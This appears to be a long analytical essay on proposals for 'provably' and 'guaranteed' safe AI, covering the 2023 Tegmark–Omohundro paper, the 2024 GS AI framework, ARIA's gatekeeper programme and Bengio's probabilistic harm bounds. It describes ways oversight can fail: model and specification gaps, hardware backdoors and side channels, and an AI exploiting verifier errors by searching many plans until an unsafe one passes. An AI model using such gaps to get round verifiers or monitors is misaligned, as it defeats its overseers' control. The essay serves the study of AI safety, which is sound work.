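Suppose the axioms for the lift describe its door, its cabin and its four signals, but leave open whether the brake can slip. They then fit one structure in which the brake always holds and the cabin never moves with the door open, and another in which the brake slips and the cabin moves while the door is open. The requirement is therefore not true in all models of the axioms, and it cannot be proved from them. But if the brake of the actual lift in the building always holds, nobody, however intelligent, can use the brake to make the cabin move with the door open. The lack of a proof shows that the axioms allow a violation, but somebody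 has to inspect the brake to find out whether the lift itself does.

The inference works for a finite machine that the axioms describe completely, and it doesn't require Gödel's theorem. One can start from the initial state and follow every possible signal until no new states appear. If the search reaches the forbidden state, the route to it is an attack; otherwise, the record of the search is a proof that the machine can't reach that state.

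But the record may be impossibly long. A device with just 1,000 bits of memory has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible states, or about 10³⁰¹. Without a shortcut, such as an invariant, no computer could finish the search, so a failure to find a proof would reveal little about whether an attack exists. The blog post *Provably Safe AI* makes a similar objection. It calls the inference reasonable if people ask for exactly the safety properties they need and can search for proofs with unlimited computing power, but says the argument otherwise "goes a bit too far".

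Without the assumption of finitely many states, the second step can fail even for a program whose code is fully known. The authors recommend ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, as a foundation for their proofs. For example, a vault controller with unlimited memory could check every possible proof in ZFC, one after another, and open the door only if it found a proof of a contradiction. If ZFC is consistent, as nearly all mathematicians believe, the door will never open, but Gödel's *incompleteness* theorem implies that ZFC cannot then prove this. The completeness theorem does supply a structure in which the door opens, but only at a step whose number is larger than every ordinary number, which no actual run of the program would reach. A real controller has limited memory, so the authors' appeal to finitely many states does exclude this example, but it leaves them with the impossibly long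 search.

The opposite problem is the model gap, where the model omits something that matters in the real system. The paper gives a good example. Researchers had shown how to hide an extra capacitor in a chip. A rarely used instruction gradually charges the capacitor until it opens a backdoor. A model that describes the chip as zeros and ones leaves out the capacitor, so a security proof based on that model would not rule out the attack.

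In the Future of Life Institute interview, Omohundro described other attacks of this type. A deep-learning model can work out a password from the sound of someone typing it. In another case, someone recovered secret information from 100 yards away by using a telescope to watch a computer's power light flicker. He proposed shielding, an internal battery and sensors inside the chip, and the paper adds controlled manufacture and hardware that is easy to inspect. All of these would help, and engineers could add each one to the axioms, but they could not prove that they had listed every channel an attacker might use.

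The argument for the "only path" is more persuasive as a criticism of the alternatives than as a case for proof. Tests can reveal faults but cannot show that there are none. The paper also cites a theoretical result that adversarial prompts can still trigger an undesired behaviour if training has weakened it without removing it. Neither testing nor training of this kind can therefore guarantee safety, but it doesn't follow that a proof can guarantee it in the physical world.

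The word "only" also depends on the premise that nothing less than a guarantee is enough. The interviewer questioned this, pointing out that engineers normally work with probabilities. Omohundro replied that aircraft designers worry about birds hitting engines and mostly face no adversary, while every AGI would be as good at breaking into systems as the best human hacker. To be confident of safety, he said, "we need to base it on absolute guarantees". He is right that a failure rate measured under ordinary conditions may be useless against an opponent who chooses the conditions. That is a reason to want an absolute guarantee, but it doesn't show that one is available. The seL4 developers, who have more experience with formal verification than almost anyone, say that no such guarantee is available for the physical world.

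### The strongest sentences and their conditions

The claim that "no matter how superintelligent an AI is, it can't do what's provably impossible" best sums up the paper. Whether it is true depends on what "provably impossible" means. If it means impossible in the real world, the claim is true but trivial, since nobody can do what is impossible. If it means that somebody has derived the impossibility from a formal description, an AI may well be able to do the supposedly impossible thing, because the description may be wrong.

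Some proofs do come close to what the authors wanted. Omohundro told the interviewer that he was trying to design provable contracts without public-key cryptography, which includes Rabin's scheme, because its security depends on assumptions that nobody has proved. He preferred methods such as the one-time pad, which combines a message with a random key of the same length that is used only once. If an encrypted bit is 1, the original may have been 0 with a key bit of 1, or 1 with a key bit of 0, and both are equally consistent with what an eavesdropper sees. No amount of intelligence or computing power can recover the original from the encrypted message alone, so the attacker's best remaining option is to steal the key.

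Protecting the key is a matter of physics and engineering. The main tool proposed is zeroisation, in which a device erases its secret keys when its sensors detect tampering. Omohundro admitted that an enemy could easily disable such a device, since even a clumsy attempt to break in would trigger the erasure. He hoped eventually for "a physics proof" that no physically possible attack could get at the secret bits, but nobody had one at the time.

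The other strong sentence is about provable contracts. The authors write that a system will comply because it is "provably physically impossible for the system to violate the contract", not because it fears a court. They compare compliant hardware to the laws of physics, and say that it can no more run forbidden code than the universe can operate a perpetual-motion machine. The comparison is reasonable as long as software can affect the chip only in the ways the chip's designers intended. The row-hammer attack shows that this condition can fail, which gives hardware a loophole that the laws of physics don't have.

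The same paper contains conditions that are much more cautious than either sentence:

| Subject | What the authors concede |
|---|---|
| Compliance | It means meeting "certain formal specifications" |
| Physical devices | Treating a device as a computation is an approximation, and somebody still has to measure and bound the error |
| Attackers | The hardware that checks proofs should "ideally" be provably safe against "specified levels of attack", and an adversary with enough energy can probably destroy any device |
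| Sensors | An attacker might hack a camera and alter its pictures, so researchers need a way to measure and increase reliability |
| Tools | Fully automatic verification powerful enough for the proposal does not yet exist |

The condition about approximation error is the most important for the physical claim. Suppose a drone must stay at least 100 metres from a runway, and its position sensor can be wrong by up to 5 metres. A proof that the *measured* distance never falls below 100 metres allows a real distance of 95. If engineers raise the limit in the specification to 105, the proof also covers the real requirement. This is a good way to carry a guarantee from a model to a device, as long as the 5-metre bound is correct, but an attacker who broadcasts false positioning signals can make the error as large as they like.

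The paper defines compliance in its main text and admits there that the tools are missing. The conditions about devices, attackers and sensors come later, in a list of research problems that the authors call an appendix, so a reader who stops at the argument for the "only path" will find the physical claims without most of their conditions. *Provably Safe AI*, a sympathetic blog post, noted the mismatch within a month. It calls the strategy plausible and gives it something like a 50% chance of significantly reducing AI risk if the world agreed to require it. But its author was uncomfortable with the paper's claim to mathematical certainty about hardware. The blogger pointed out that the paper aims only to make sensors more reliable, and complained of "mildly conflicting messages about how much certainty the paper is aiming for".

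### Correct proofs of the wrong rule

The authors expected readers to ask whether it was too early to work on provable safety when nobody can formally specify "don't harm humans". They answered that much valuable work does not depend on having that specification. For example, they wrote, it is quite easy to specify that nobody can access a computer without valid credentials, and software that really met this requirement would make it harder for criminals to steal or misuse AI systems.

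Omohundro compared such rules to the guard rail on a mountain road, which keeps cars from going over the cliff but has nothing to do with speed limits or safe overtaking. He thought that coarse rules around the most dangerous equipment, such as nuclear weapons or DNA synthesisers, could prevent extinction before anyone had worked out the details of human values. The first rules would mostly be existing human regulations in a form that a machine can check.

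Omohundro also gave an example of how a coarse rule can go wrong. Abolishing electricity and locking people in little cities would satisfy a rule against technology killing everybody, although hardly anyone would call the result safe. When the interviewer asked whether a bug in one contract might spread to others that depend on it, Omohundro said that full verification would exclude ordinary bugs. He still saw "a huge risk" that a contract would correctly enforce a rule that people did not really want.

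People would then need a way to change the rule, and attackers could target any such mechanism. Meta-contracts are meant to address this. A contract about drones, for example, might have to be provably consistent with one that encodes national law, and that one with something like a constitution. Only an agreed procedure, such as a vote, could change any of them. A proof can establish that a lower rule does not conflict with a higher one, but there is no higher rule to check the top ones against. Omohundro acknowledged that the technology was morally neutral and that a totalitarian government could use it to enforce whatever it liked. Tegmark and Omohundro also conceded in the paper that no amount of technical safety work will be enough if the first company to build superintelligence can capture its own government.

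The interviewer also asked for a working example of a provably safe system, even in a limited domain. Omohundro said they did not have one yet. The paper was only a few weeks old, and nobody had put its components together, although each had precursors.

### "Provable" as a claim about physics

In his December talk, Tegmark presented the addition program as evidence that the approach was not impossible. He also said that he and Omohundro used "provable" to mean that the laws of physics ruled the harm out, and that convincing a judge would not be enough. This is a much stronger requirement than the paper's own definition, under which a system complies if it provably meets certain formal specifications, which leaves both the model gap and the specification gap open.

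Physics rules out some attacks. Suppose a chip must answer a random question with a secret key, and the correct answer comes back within a microsecond. Light travels about 300 metres in that time, so whatever answered is at most 150 metres away. No intelligence can get round this limit, and a regulator could use it to check that an AI chip has stayed inside a licensed building. But the test only locates whatever holds the key. If somebody has copied the key into a second device and left that one in the building, the chip itself could be anywhere. The speed limit of light is a very reliable premise, but the guarantee also depends on nobody having copied the key, which people have to secure by engineering.

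Later in the same talk Tegmark asked for something weaker. He proposed that AGI should be illegal without provable safety bounds, or "without quantitative safety bounds at least", just as it is illegal to sell a drug without figures on how many patients will suffer side effects. Those figures are statistical estimates from clinical trials, and they allow for some patients being harmed. A regulator who accepted similar figures for AI would require only an estimate of how likely harm is, which is much easier to provide than a proof that harm is physically impossible. The regulator would also give up the protection against a deliberate adversary that had been the main reason for insisting on proof.

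However, a bound on probability can itself be proved. One of the research problems in the September paper was already to verify programs that reason with probabilities, so that developers could prove that undesirable outcomes have probabilities "below specified limits". Tegmark did not say in the talk whether his minimum demand was for proven bounds like these or for estimates like those from drug trials. He ended by inviting the audience to a discussion of "quantitative safety bounds" the next day, about five months before *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* appeared.

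## 2024: guaranteed safe AI and quantitative safety guarantees

In May 2024 Dalrymple, Tegmark, Omohundro, Russell, Seshia and twelve co-authors combined their separate proposals under the name "guaranteed safe AI" (GS AI). They wanted AI developers to supply numerical estimates of risk, as other engineers already do. They write that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years, and that better theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade. With such figures for AI, a society could decide how much risk to accept and hold developers to that limit.

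In this framework, the AI may remain a black box. When it proposes an action, the world model predicts the action's effects, and the verifier checks whether the prediction meets the specification, which defines acceptable effects. This world model is separate from any model of the world the AI has learned. In *Guaranteed Safe AI?*, an interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, co-author Nora Ammann describes the three components as a gate.

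Dalrymple and colleagues separate the model of the environment from the AI because, they argue, a readable model of the environment may be easier to build than a readable AI. The rules of chess, for example, are much simpler than a program that plays chess well. But people wrote the rules of chess, and nobody has a comparable set of rules for the human body or the economy. The co-authors accept that which is easier to build is an empirical question in each domain.

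### The definition

A guaranteed safe AI system has a quantitative safety guarantee that comes from a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. Definition 3.1 of the paper adds three criteria:

1. The specification expresses society's risk criteria, which people should ideally settle by collective deliberation.
2. The verifier provides a quantitative guarantee that the system satisfies the specification with respect to the world model.
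3. The world model covers all potential future effects of the system and its environment that matter to the specification. Where feasible, it over-approximates them.

The second criterion makes the guarantee conditional. The third requires that the model gap contain nothing dangerous, which no verifier can check because a verifier works inside the model. The lift table in the first section fails this third criterion because it leaves out the case where two signals arrive together, and the omission doesn't show up in the proof about the table.

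The guarantee can take several forms. The strongest is a proof that the system will always meet the specification, whatever its inputs. A weaker form is a sound upper bound on the probability of a violation. If developers can produce neither, an estimate of such a bound also qualifies under the definition, provided that the estimate converges with more computation.

An appendix states the definition formally:

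- A policy π takes the history of observations and actions and returns a probability distribution over the next action.
- A world model *m* takes a state and an action and returns a *set* of probability distributions over the next observation and state.
- A specification ψ assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each pair of policy and world model.
- A verifier V computes or estimates that number and returns a set of possible values, such as an interval.

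The system qualifies if V(π, *m*) lies in some permissible set.

Suppose the lift's engineers know that its brake slips with the door open on at most one trip in a million, but have no reason to think any rate below that is more likely than another. This is Knightian uncertainty, which can't be expressed as a single probability. The world model therefore contains one distribution for every slip rate from zero to one in a million. Let ψ be the lowest probability, across all these distributions, that the lift completes a thousand trips safely, which is about 0.999. A verifier with limited time might return the interval from 0.998 to 1. If the permissible set is everything from 0.99 to 1, the lift qualifies because the whole interval falls within that set.

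The formal definition does not specify the permissible set. A regulator who accepted any value above 0.5 could call a very dangerous lift "guaranteed safe" and still satisfy the definition, which is why the first criterion matters so much.

The appendix also allows a verifier that never finishes but keeps improving its answer, for example by narrowing an interval from 0.9–1 to 0.99–1. The footnote about this reverses the inclusion sign, presumably by mistake, so as written the intervals would widen over time.

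### World models, from none to physics and back to none

Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models on six levels, by how much safety each would give if it worked. Take an AI that decides how much insulin a hospital pump gives each patient:

| Level | World model | For the insulin pump |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None, so assumptions stay hidden in the training data and the code | The AI has learned from past patients, and nobody has written down what it assumes |
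| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | A neural network predicts blood sugar |
| 2 | A learned generator of causal models, which people test against models they already know | Testers check that the generator gives enough weight to the textbook account of insulin |
| 3 | Causal models that human experts audit in full | Physiologists read every equation |
| 4 | Models with a proof that they are sound abstractions of physical law | A proof connects the model of the pump and the body to physics |
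| 5 | None, because the specification must hold in every possible world | The program never sends the pump a number above 10 |

The main difference between Levels 1 and 3 is how much people can inspect. One way to move up the levels is to have language models write the world model as probabilistic programs, which experts can then read and correct. According to the paper, the difficulty is getting such programs to predict accurately.

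The paper places the physics-based world models of Tegmark and Omohundro's 2023 proposal at level 4. A sound abstraction is a sound over-approximation. In the lift model, a door 40 centimetres ajar counts as "open", and the model must allow a move that matches whatever the physical door does next. Proving from the laws of physics that a model does this would take immense computation. Dalrymple and colleagues hope to reduce this by stacking approximate models on one another, as scientists treat fluids as molecules and molecules as atoms.

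Goertzel had worried in 2010 that a revision of physics might make such proofs irrelevant. The 2024 paper contains the reasonable reply that existing theories are accurate within known limits, that a specification can require the system to stay inside those limits, and that quantum gravity seems to have no bearing on present AI systems. A footnote contains the more damaging concession that even perfect physics would not be enough for safety, because whether a molecule is toxic depends on facts about human cells that nobody can deduce from physical laws alone. People have to learn those facts from data, and conclusions drawn from data carry the uncertainty that the physics was meant to remove.

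A Level 5 proof assumes nothing about the patient's body, so a mistake about the body cannot invalidate it. But the rule doesn't establish whether ten units will kill this particular patient. Level 5, the top of the scale, therefore works well for rules about software and sensors but poorly for rules about people, which is why Dalrymple and colleagues expect a single system to mix levels.

They also doubt that anybody can build a model of human behaviour that is both readable and highly accurate, since such a model would itself amount to artificial general intelligence. They suggest listing everything a person might do, without probabilities, and making the verifier check every case. This keeps the model readable but can severely restrict what the AI is allowed to do. For example, if a pedestrian may step into the road at any moment, a self-driving car that must never hit one can hardly move.

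### Specifications and the meaning of harm

The scale for specifications has eight levels:

| Level | Specification | For the insulin pump |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | The pump follows the AI |
| 1 | The intuitions of human judges | Doctors look at a plan and say whether it seems safe |
| 2 | A rule in ordinary language that a black-box AI interprets | "Do not harm the patient" |
| 3 | Hand-written formal rules for limited properties | Never more than ten units in an hour |
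| 4 | Formal logic that uses neural networks for some concepts | Stop if the patient is in distress, where a network recognises distress |
| 5 | Rules that AI assembles from parts, all of which people have audited | AI drafts a rule for each type of patient, and doctors check every part |
| 6 | Hand-written formal rules for comprehensive safety | A complete formal definition of harm to a patient |
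| 7 | Everything people might want, in all contexts | The right treatment by every standard anybody cares about |

Engineers routinely write Level 3 specifications, for example to keep a drone inside a safe region. Most of the rules in the 2023 proposal, such as "no login without valid credentials", are also at this level. Specifications at higher levels are harder. If a chatbot must never give harmful advice, the verifier needs a very detailed world model to trace the advice's consequences. If the chatbot must only avoid advice that it *believes* to be harmful, verification requires a reliable way to read its beliefs. A measurable substitute for harm may also track actual harm well only until a capable AI starts to optimise for the substitute.

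Dalrymple and colleagues offer a formal starting point for defining harm. Each outcome has a utility between 0 and 1, and each context has a default utility that counts as normal. An event harms somebody if the outcome's utility is below the default and a different event would have led to a better outcome.

If the default for the pump's patient is 0.8, a ten-unit overdose is a harm when it causes a dangerous drop in blood sugar, worth 0.3, and five units would have led to 0.9. If every possible dose would have led to 0.3, the pump has not harmed the patient. A dose that leads to 0.85 when another would have led to 0.95 isn't a harm either, because 0.85 is above the default. But if the default were 0.2, the overdose would not be a harm, because 0.3 would also be above the default. Whoever sets the default therefore decides much of what the proof will mean. The appendix that presents this definition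 describes putting it into a complex world model as, "to put it mildly, a challenge".

A specification must also have a level at which it is fully met, such as "keep the chance of injury below one in a million." A system that has reached that level gains nothing from going further, whereas a powerful system told to "make patients as healthy as possible" could always try to do more.

The paper's eight worked examples vary in how precisely they specify safety. One is to translate a program from the language C into Rust, and its specification is that the new program behaves like the old one and lacks certain security flaws, which is close to something a verifier could use. Others include screening orders for DNA and stabilising the climate. The specification for a household robot includes "ensuring no harm comes to humans", which only names a property that somebody would have to define.

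The self-driving car falls in between. Ben Goldhaber, another co-author, points out in the Cognitive Revolution interview that a car should stay on its side of a double yellow line, except when it has to swerve around a person. The paper handles such conflicts with a "rulebook" that ranks the rules, so that avoiding a person can take priority over staying on the correct side of the line.

### Verifiers, from spot checks to proofs

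| Level | What the verifier provides |
|---|---|
| 0 | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1–3 | Tests: ad hoc at first, then standardised, then partly randomised |
| 4–5 | Automated searches for inputs that cause a failure, from outside the system (4) or with a view of its internals (5) |
| 6–7 | A probabilistic search that would cover every input if it ran for ever, with Level 7 looking first where failure seems likeliest |
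| 8 | The same, with a formula for how much remains uncovered after a finite time |
| 9 | A sound bound on the probability of failure, which may be zero relative to the world model |
| 10 | The same, with a proof short enough for people to read and check |

Dalrymple and colleagues write that the verifier must reach Level 8, 9 or 10 to provide strong guarantees. Yet their definition also accepts the much weaker asymptotic guarantees of Levels 6 and 7. Suppose a controller has no accidents in a thousand simulated runs, so its accident rate is estimated at zero. If the true rate in the model is 0.2%, there is about a 13.5% chance of this result. More runs will eventually correct the estimate, but without a Level 8 formula nobody knows how far off it is when someone has to decide whether to deploy the system.

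According to a footnote, Level 9 is enough for a formal proof, because people can rely on a short checker instead of reading the proof. The machine-checked proofs in the 2023 proposal fit Level 9.

Such proofs take a great deal of work, and the co-authors hope that AI will greatly reduce it. In one design, a language model translates the mathematical literature into formal statements and a second model tries to prove them. Every statement that the checker accepts, and that turns out to be useful elsewhere, becomes training data for both models. The co-authors expect the training to be fairly safe because the AI would learn only mathematics and computer science and would act only on a theorem prover. This process would help with finding proofs, but it would not help with deciding what the specification of a hospital pump should be, because theorems from the literature don't cover that.

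### How model error accumulates

A Level 9 verifier does not reduce errors in the world model. The formula in the first section gives a guarantee of only (1 − ε)ⁿ over *n* steps, where ε is an upper bound on the chance of a model error at each step. If ε is one in a thousand, the guarantee falls to about 37% after a thousand steps.

As long as *n*ε is small, the permitted risk is roughly *n*ε. A 99.9% guarantee over a million steps therefore requires an ε near one in a billion. A controller that acts ten times a second takes a million steps in about 28 hours.

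It is hard to see how anyone could justify a figure like one in a billion. To support it by testing, at 95% confidence, engineers would need about three billion consecutive steps without a model error, which would take that controller nine and a half years. A thousand copies could complete those steps in three and a half days, but the result would cover only the conditions those copies encountered.

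The formula also requires ε to limit the chance of an error at each step *given that there has been none so far*. If every run of a thousand steps contains exactly one error, at a random point, each step is wrong with probability one in a thousand, as in the 37% example, but no run is free of error. When *n*ε is small, the distinction hardly matters, since the risk cannot exceed *n*ε in either case.

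A capable AI may make errors in the world model more dangerous just by searching through many plans. Suppose it considers a thousand plans, all harmful, and the world model wrongly rates one as safe. The verifier rejects the other 999 and passes that one, so an error rate of one in a thousand across all the plans becomes 100% among the plans that pass.

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest two precautions in addition to the proof. Developers can verify a system for only a short period and shut it down unless it passes verification again. Splitting a million steps into a thousand periods does not change the total risk unless people use the pauses to correct the model. Developers can also watch for observations that the model did not predict and switch to a backup when they see one. The backup has to suit the task, because switching off the controller of a moving car is itself dangerous. Monitoring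 helps only with errors that show up before the damage is done.

### The objection that the world is too complex

Dalrymple and colleagues raise the objection that perhaps nobody can build a world model accurate enough to support quantitative safety guarantees, because the world is too complicated and in places chaotic. They give three replies.

One reply is that a world model can include its own uncertainty, so an unreliable model produces a weaker guarantee. This answers the charge that the method must lead to false confidence, provided that people estimate the uncertainty honestly. But the guarantee may still be too weak to be useful. For example, a verifier could work as specified and return "safe with probability between 0.1 and 1", which gives the operator almost no information.

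They also argue that sufficiently accurate models must be possible, because the most worrying AI systems are those that can carry out complicated plans reliably, and such systems must be able to predict the world well. This argument has some merit, but the AI's knowledge may be stored in a network that nobody can interpret, which is Level 1 on their scale. The verifier must also be right about every plan it lets through, whereas an AI can do harm by predicting the results of one plan that works.

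Their last reply is that every approach to safety depends on beliefs about the world, and a world model only makes them explicit. Anyone who deploys an AI after testing it assumes that the tests resemble real use. Ammann likewise says in the interview that critics can attack an assumption once it is explicit. This seems right, and the co-authors also see it as a political advantage, since regulators and the public could dispute the assumptions too. But the reply goes too far in concluding that if no model is accurate enough to ensure a property, then presumably nothing can ensure it. Traditional builders put up arches that stood for centuries without any mathematical model of the forces in them, although they couldn't state the probability of collapse in advance.

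### ARIA's gatekeeper

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public body, set out to test the idea in practice. Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, described the programme he would direct there. Its central device was a "gatekeeper", which lets an AI system act only within agreed limits. In ARIA's version the gatekeeper is a whole workflow:

1. Frontier models, the most capable general AI systems, help human experts write a mathematical model of the task and a specification. People audit both.
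2. Other copies search for a proof that the chance of harm stays below a stated limit, and a simple, formally verified program checks the proof.
3. A training process turns a frontier model into a network that is easier to verify. If verification fails during use, a cautious backup policy takes over.

Barrier certificates are among the kinds of proof that Dalrymple wanted the checker to accept. They serve the same purpose for systems that involve chance as invariants did for the lift. Suppose the strain on a power grid runs from 0, where the grid has recovered, to 10, where it blacks out. In the world model, strain between these levels rises by one each minute with a probability of at most one third, and otherwise falls by one. Strain level *k* gets a score of 2ᵏ/1024, so a blackout scores 1. Each minute the score doubles if the strain rises and halves if it falls, so on average it never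 grows.

A grid at level 2 has a score of 4/1024. The chance of a blackout before recovery is at most 4/1024, or about 0.4%, because a higher chance would push the average final score above the starting score. The bound is sound but not exact, since the true risk is about 0.3% if the probability of a rise is one third. The certificate also covers every lower probability of a rise, so the engineers don't need to know the exact value. But if the strain actually rises half the time, the risk is 20%, and the engineers couldn't tell that from the certificate.

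Dalrymple divided the work to address three objections he expected from sceptics. The first was that nobody can formally specify safety in the real world, so one group would build a modelling language for experts who are not mathematicians. The second was that a provably safe AI could not compete, so another group would train a controller that had a proven bound and outperformed uncertified ones in simulation. The third was that nobody would use such a system, so a third group would put one into service. Possible uses included balancing the electricity grid, planning clinical trials and managing mobile-phone networks.

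The plan targeted Levels 2 to 4 on the paper's scale for world models. Dalrymple at first considered only verifiers that produce sound bounds, but after feedback he widened the scope to Levels 7 to 9, which allows estimates with only asymptotic guarantees if the method includes adversarial training. A project could therefore meet the programme's terms with a verifier one level below what the paper requires for strong guarantees.

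He also required test applications to be well understood in principle and not too sensitive to small differences in their starting conditions. These conditions are sensible for a first demonstration, but they exclude most of the difficulties that make the objection about complexity persuasive. Success on an electricity grid would be good evidence about grids and similar systems, but much weaker evidence about an AI that advises governments or talks to millions of people.

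Dalrymple thought that rival developers might find it rational to commit to this route together if researchers came to agree that it could deliver safe superhuman AI within 15 years, and more than 5% of the value of unconstrained AI along the way. He presented this as the result of a simplified game-theoretic model. He also saw a danger if the approach succeeded, because a method for making AI obey any specification would also make it obey bad ones. He planned to make the modelling language and checker public and keep the machine-learning work under tight security.

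### Bengio's convergent bounds

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning and another of the 17 co-authors, came to the same vocabulary from statistics. In *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds* (February 2024), he wrote that people must avoid confidently wrong predictions about harm from a superintelligent AI. Standard machine learning is prone to such predictions because it settles on one explanation of the data even when several fit. Bengio wanted the AI to keep all the plausible explanations, or theories, and weight each by its posterior probability, which is how likely it is given the data.

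*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, which Bengio and others published in August 2024, turns this into a test for individual actions. Because nobody knows which theory is true, the paper searches for theories that are both cautious and plausible and uses them to limit the probability of harm under the true one. A simple version multiplies each theory's posterior probability by the chance of harm it predicts and picks the theory with the largest product.

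Say the AI behind the insulin pump proposes eight units for a patient, and three theories fit the patient's record:

| Theory | Posterior probability | Predicted chance of harm | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal metabolism | 90% | 0.01% | 0.009% |
| Kidneys that clear insulin slowly | 9% | 20% | 1.8% |
| A rare tumour that already produces insulin | 1% | 90% | 0.9% |

The dose looks almost harmless under the most likely theory, and averaging over all three theories gives a 2.7% probability of harm. With a 5% limit, either estimate would allow the dose. The search instead selects the kidney theory, which gives a 20% probability of harm, so the dose is blocked.

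If the patient has the tumour, the true figure is 90%, far above 20%, so the bound is wrong at this point, although the decision is right. When the observations are independent and come from the same source, more of them will normally raise the probability of the true theory until the search selects it or a more pessimistic one, and from then on the bound holds. This assumes that the true theory is on the list. If nobody had thought of the tumour, more data would never have led to it.

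The August paper also covers observations that are not independent, which is the usual case when an AI's own actions affect what it sees next. With a probability of at least 95%, the true theory's probability will never fall below one twentieth of its initial value. If the tumour theory started at 1 in 100, the pump can consider every theory above 1 in 2,000 and take the worst prediction, which is 90%. This makes the pump extremely cautious, since any far-fetched theory above that threshold can block a treatment. The designers also have to guess the true theory's initial probability, because they don't know which theory is true.

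"Convergent" refers to two processes in this work. More data bring the posterior probabilities closer to the truth. But no computer can calculate those probabilities exactly for realistic problems, so a neural network has to approximate them. Dalrymple and colleagues expect the approximation to improve with a larger network and longer training, and they describe the resulting world model as Level 2, or Level 4 if it passes further checks. Until the approximation is close enough, the network's output is only an estimate of a bound.

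The guardrail would also have to run while the AI is in use. In *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, Bengio admits that a full theory of the world will generally be too large for the calculation. He suggests using partial explanations instead, like the cautious stories people tell themselves before a risky decision about what could go wrong. By April 2025, in *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, he was recommending "Scientist AIs", which try to understand the world without pursuing goals in it, as monitors for AI agents.

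Someone also has to turn a rule such as "do not harm the patient" into a quantity whose probability a computer can estimate. Bengio thinks having people label enough situations by hand is impractical. He would rather have the AI learn to interpret sentences as formal variables, but then the guarantee would also depend on the AI understanding the rule as its author meant it.

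## Who changed the words, when, and for what stated reason

In December 2023 Tegmark was still asking for "provable" safety, but by May 2024 he had co-authored a paper on "guaranteed safe" AI. The dated documents suggest that the wording changed because several research programmes joined forces and needed a name that covered all of them. There is less support for the view that advocates retreated to a milder word after critics objected to the promise, though the earlier disputes over proof make that plausible.

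"Guaranteed" would be an odd word to choose to weaken the claim, since most people would take "guaranteed safe" to promise at least as much as "provably safe". Tegmark and Omohundro had already used the word in their 2023 paper, where they treated proof as the way to get a guarantee. In the abstract, they called their proposal the only path that "guarantees safe controlled AGI", and they later called proof-carrying AGI on compliant hardware apparently the only hope for "a guaranteed solution to the control problem".

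### From September 2023 to the summer of 2024

By early 2024 people were using "provably safe" for more than Tegmark and Omohundro's proposal. When Dalrymple published the plan for his ARIA programme in February, a post on the LessWrong forum, *Davidad's Provably Safe AI Architecture*, presented it as an agenda "to develop provably safe AI". Dalrymple, whose nickname is "Davidad", pointed out in a comment on the post that Tegmark and Omohundro had thanked him in their paper. He added that he and Tegmark had met before the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley in November 2023 to discuss the similarities between their ideas.

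On 21 March 2024 Horizon Events, a non-profit that organises meetings on AI safety, announced a monthly series called the Provable AI Safety Seminars, which began on 11 April. The event page, *Provable AI Safety seminars, April 2024* (Guaranteed Safe AI Seminars, 2024), describes a talk by Justice Sefas on "gatekeepers", a term ARIA also uses, that block a learning agent's unsafe actions. The page lists the host under its later name, Guaranteed Safe AI Seminars, presumably because the organisers renamed their account, so it is not evidence that anyone used the phrase "guaranteed safe" in April.

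Eight days after that seminar, researchers met in Berkeley. The page *Guaranteed Safe AI Workshop* (2024) describes them as scientists who had "independently converged on a family of approaches" and shared the ambition of quantitative safety guarantees. The page mentions the paper that came out of the meeting, so it was written or revised afterwards and doesn't establish that the participants were using the new name at the meeting.

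FAR AI's page dates the paper by Dalrymple and colleagues to 9 May. Omohundro, one of the co-authors, was due to give a seminar that same day with the old term, "provable", still in its title. The notice, Guaranteed Safe AI Seminars' *Provable AI Safety, Steve Omohundro* (2024), calls the laws of physics and mathematical proof "the only two guaranteed principles" for constraining powerful AGI.

| Date | Document | Wording | Stated reason |
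|---|---|---|---|
| 6 September 2023 | Paper on provably safe systems | "Provably safe" | Even the most powerful AGI cannot prove a false theorem |
| 11 April 2024 | First Provable AI Safety Seminar | "Provable AI safety" | None |
| 19 April 2024 | Berkeley workshop, as described later | "Guaranteed Safe AI" | The participants had converged on one family of approaches; none for the word |
| 9 May 2024 | Paper on guaranteed safe AI | "Guaranteed safe (GS) AI" | A collective name for that family; none for the word |
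| 8 July 2024 | Third version of the same paper | Same name, now in a "position paper" | None |
| Mid-2024 | Announcement that renamed the seminars | "Guaranteed Safe AI Seminars" | The new name better suits a "broad research domain" |

Only the seminar organisers explained why they preferred "guaranteed safe" to "provably safe". According to Horizon Events' *Announcing the Guaranteed Safe AI Seminars* (2024), the newer name "was established recently" and better reflected their intention to discuss a broad field. The announcement is undated but gives plans for the second half of 2024. In December 2024 the organiser, Lummis (2024), gave the same reason in *Guaranteed Safe AI Seminars 2024 review*, writing that the series had "expanded in scope and rebranded".

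The list of talks supports this. Besides Omohundro's talk on provable safety, the 2024 sessions included one by Bengio on Bayesian oracles, whose bounds hold only with enough data, and another on building AI systems out of plain code. But the organisers were adopting a name that others had coined, so their reason for finding it convenient is weaker evidence of what the 17 co-authors were thinking.

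No co-author appears to have said publicly why the group chose "guaranteed". When Joar Skalse, who shared first authorship, announced the paper by Dalrymple and colleagues on 17 May, he said it introduced "a broad research strategy" for obtaining AI systems with "provable quantitative safety" guarantees. He still used "provable" to describe the guarantees and did not explain the new name.

### The abstract in May and in July

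By the third version, dated 8 July, Dalrymple and colleagues had made two changes to the abstract. They changed "In this paper" to "In this position paper", a term for a paper that argues for a line of research instead of presenting a finished method. They also added a requirement for the world model, which in May only had to describe mathematically how the AI system affects the outside world. The July abstract says it must do so "in a way that appropriately handles both Bayesian and Knighting uncertainty" ("Knighting" is a misprint for "Knightian"). A single probability can express Bayesian uncertainty but not Knightian uncertainty, such as the engineers' uncertainty about the lift's brake.

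The added requirement could be a reply to critics, because it acknowledges that a world model may be wrong or incomplete. But the abstract, introduction and definition give no reason for the edit, and in his ARIA programme thesis Dalrymple had already asked for a framework covering both kinds of uncertainty. The published notes on the thesis's first revision mention only changes to the funding process, so the requirement probably dates from the original version of February 2024. If so, the edit put one co-author's existing requirement into the joint abstract.

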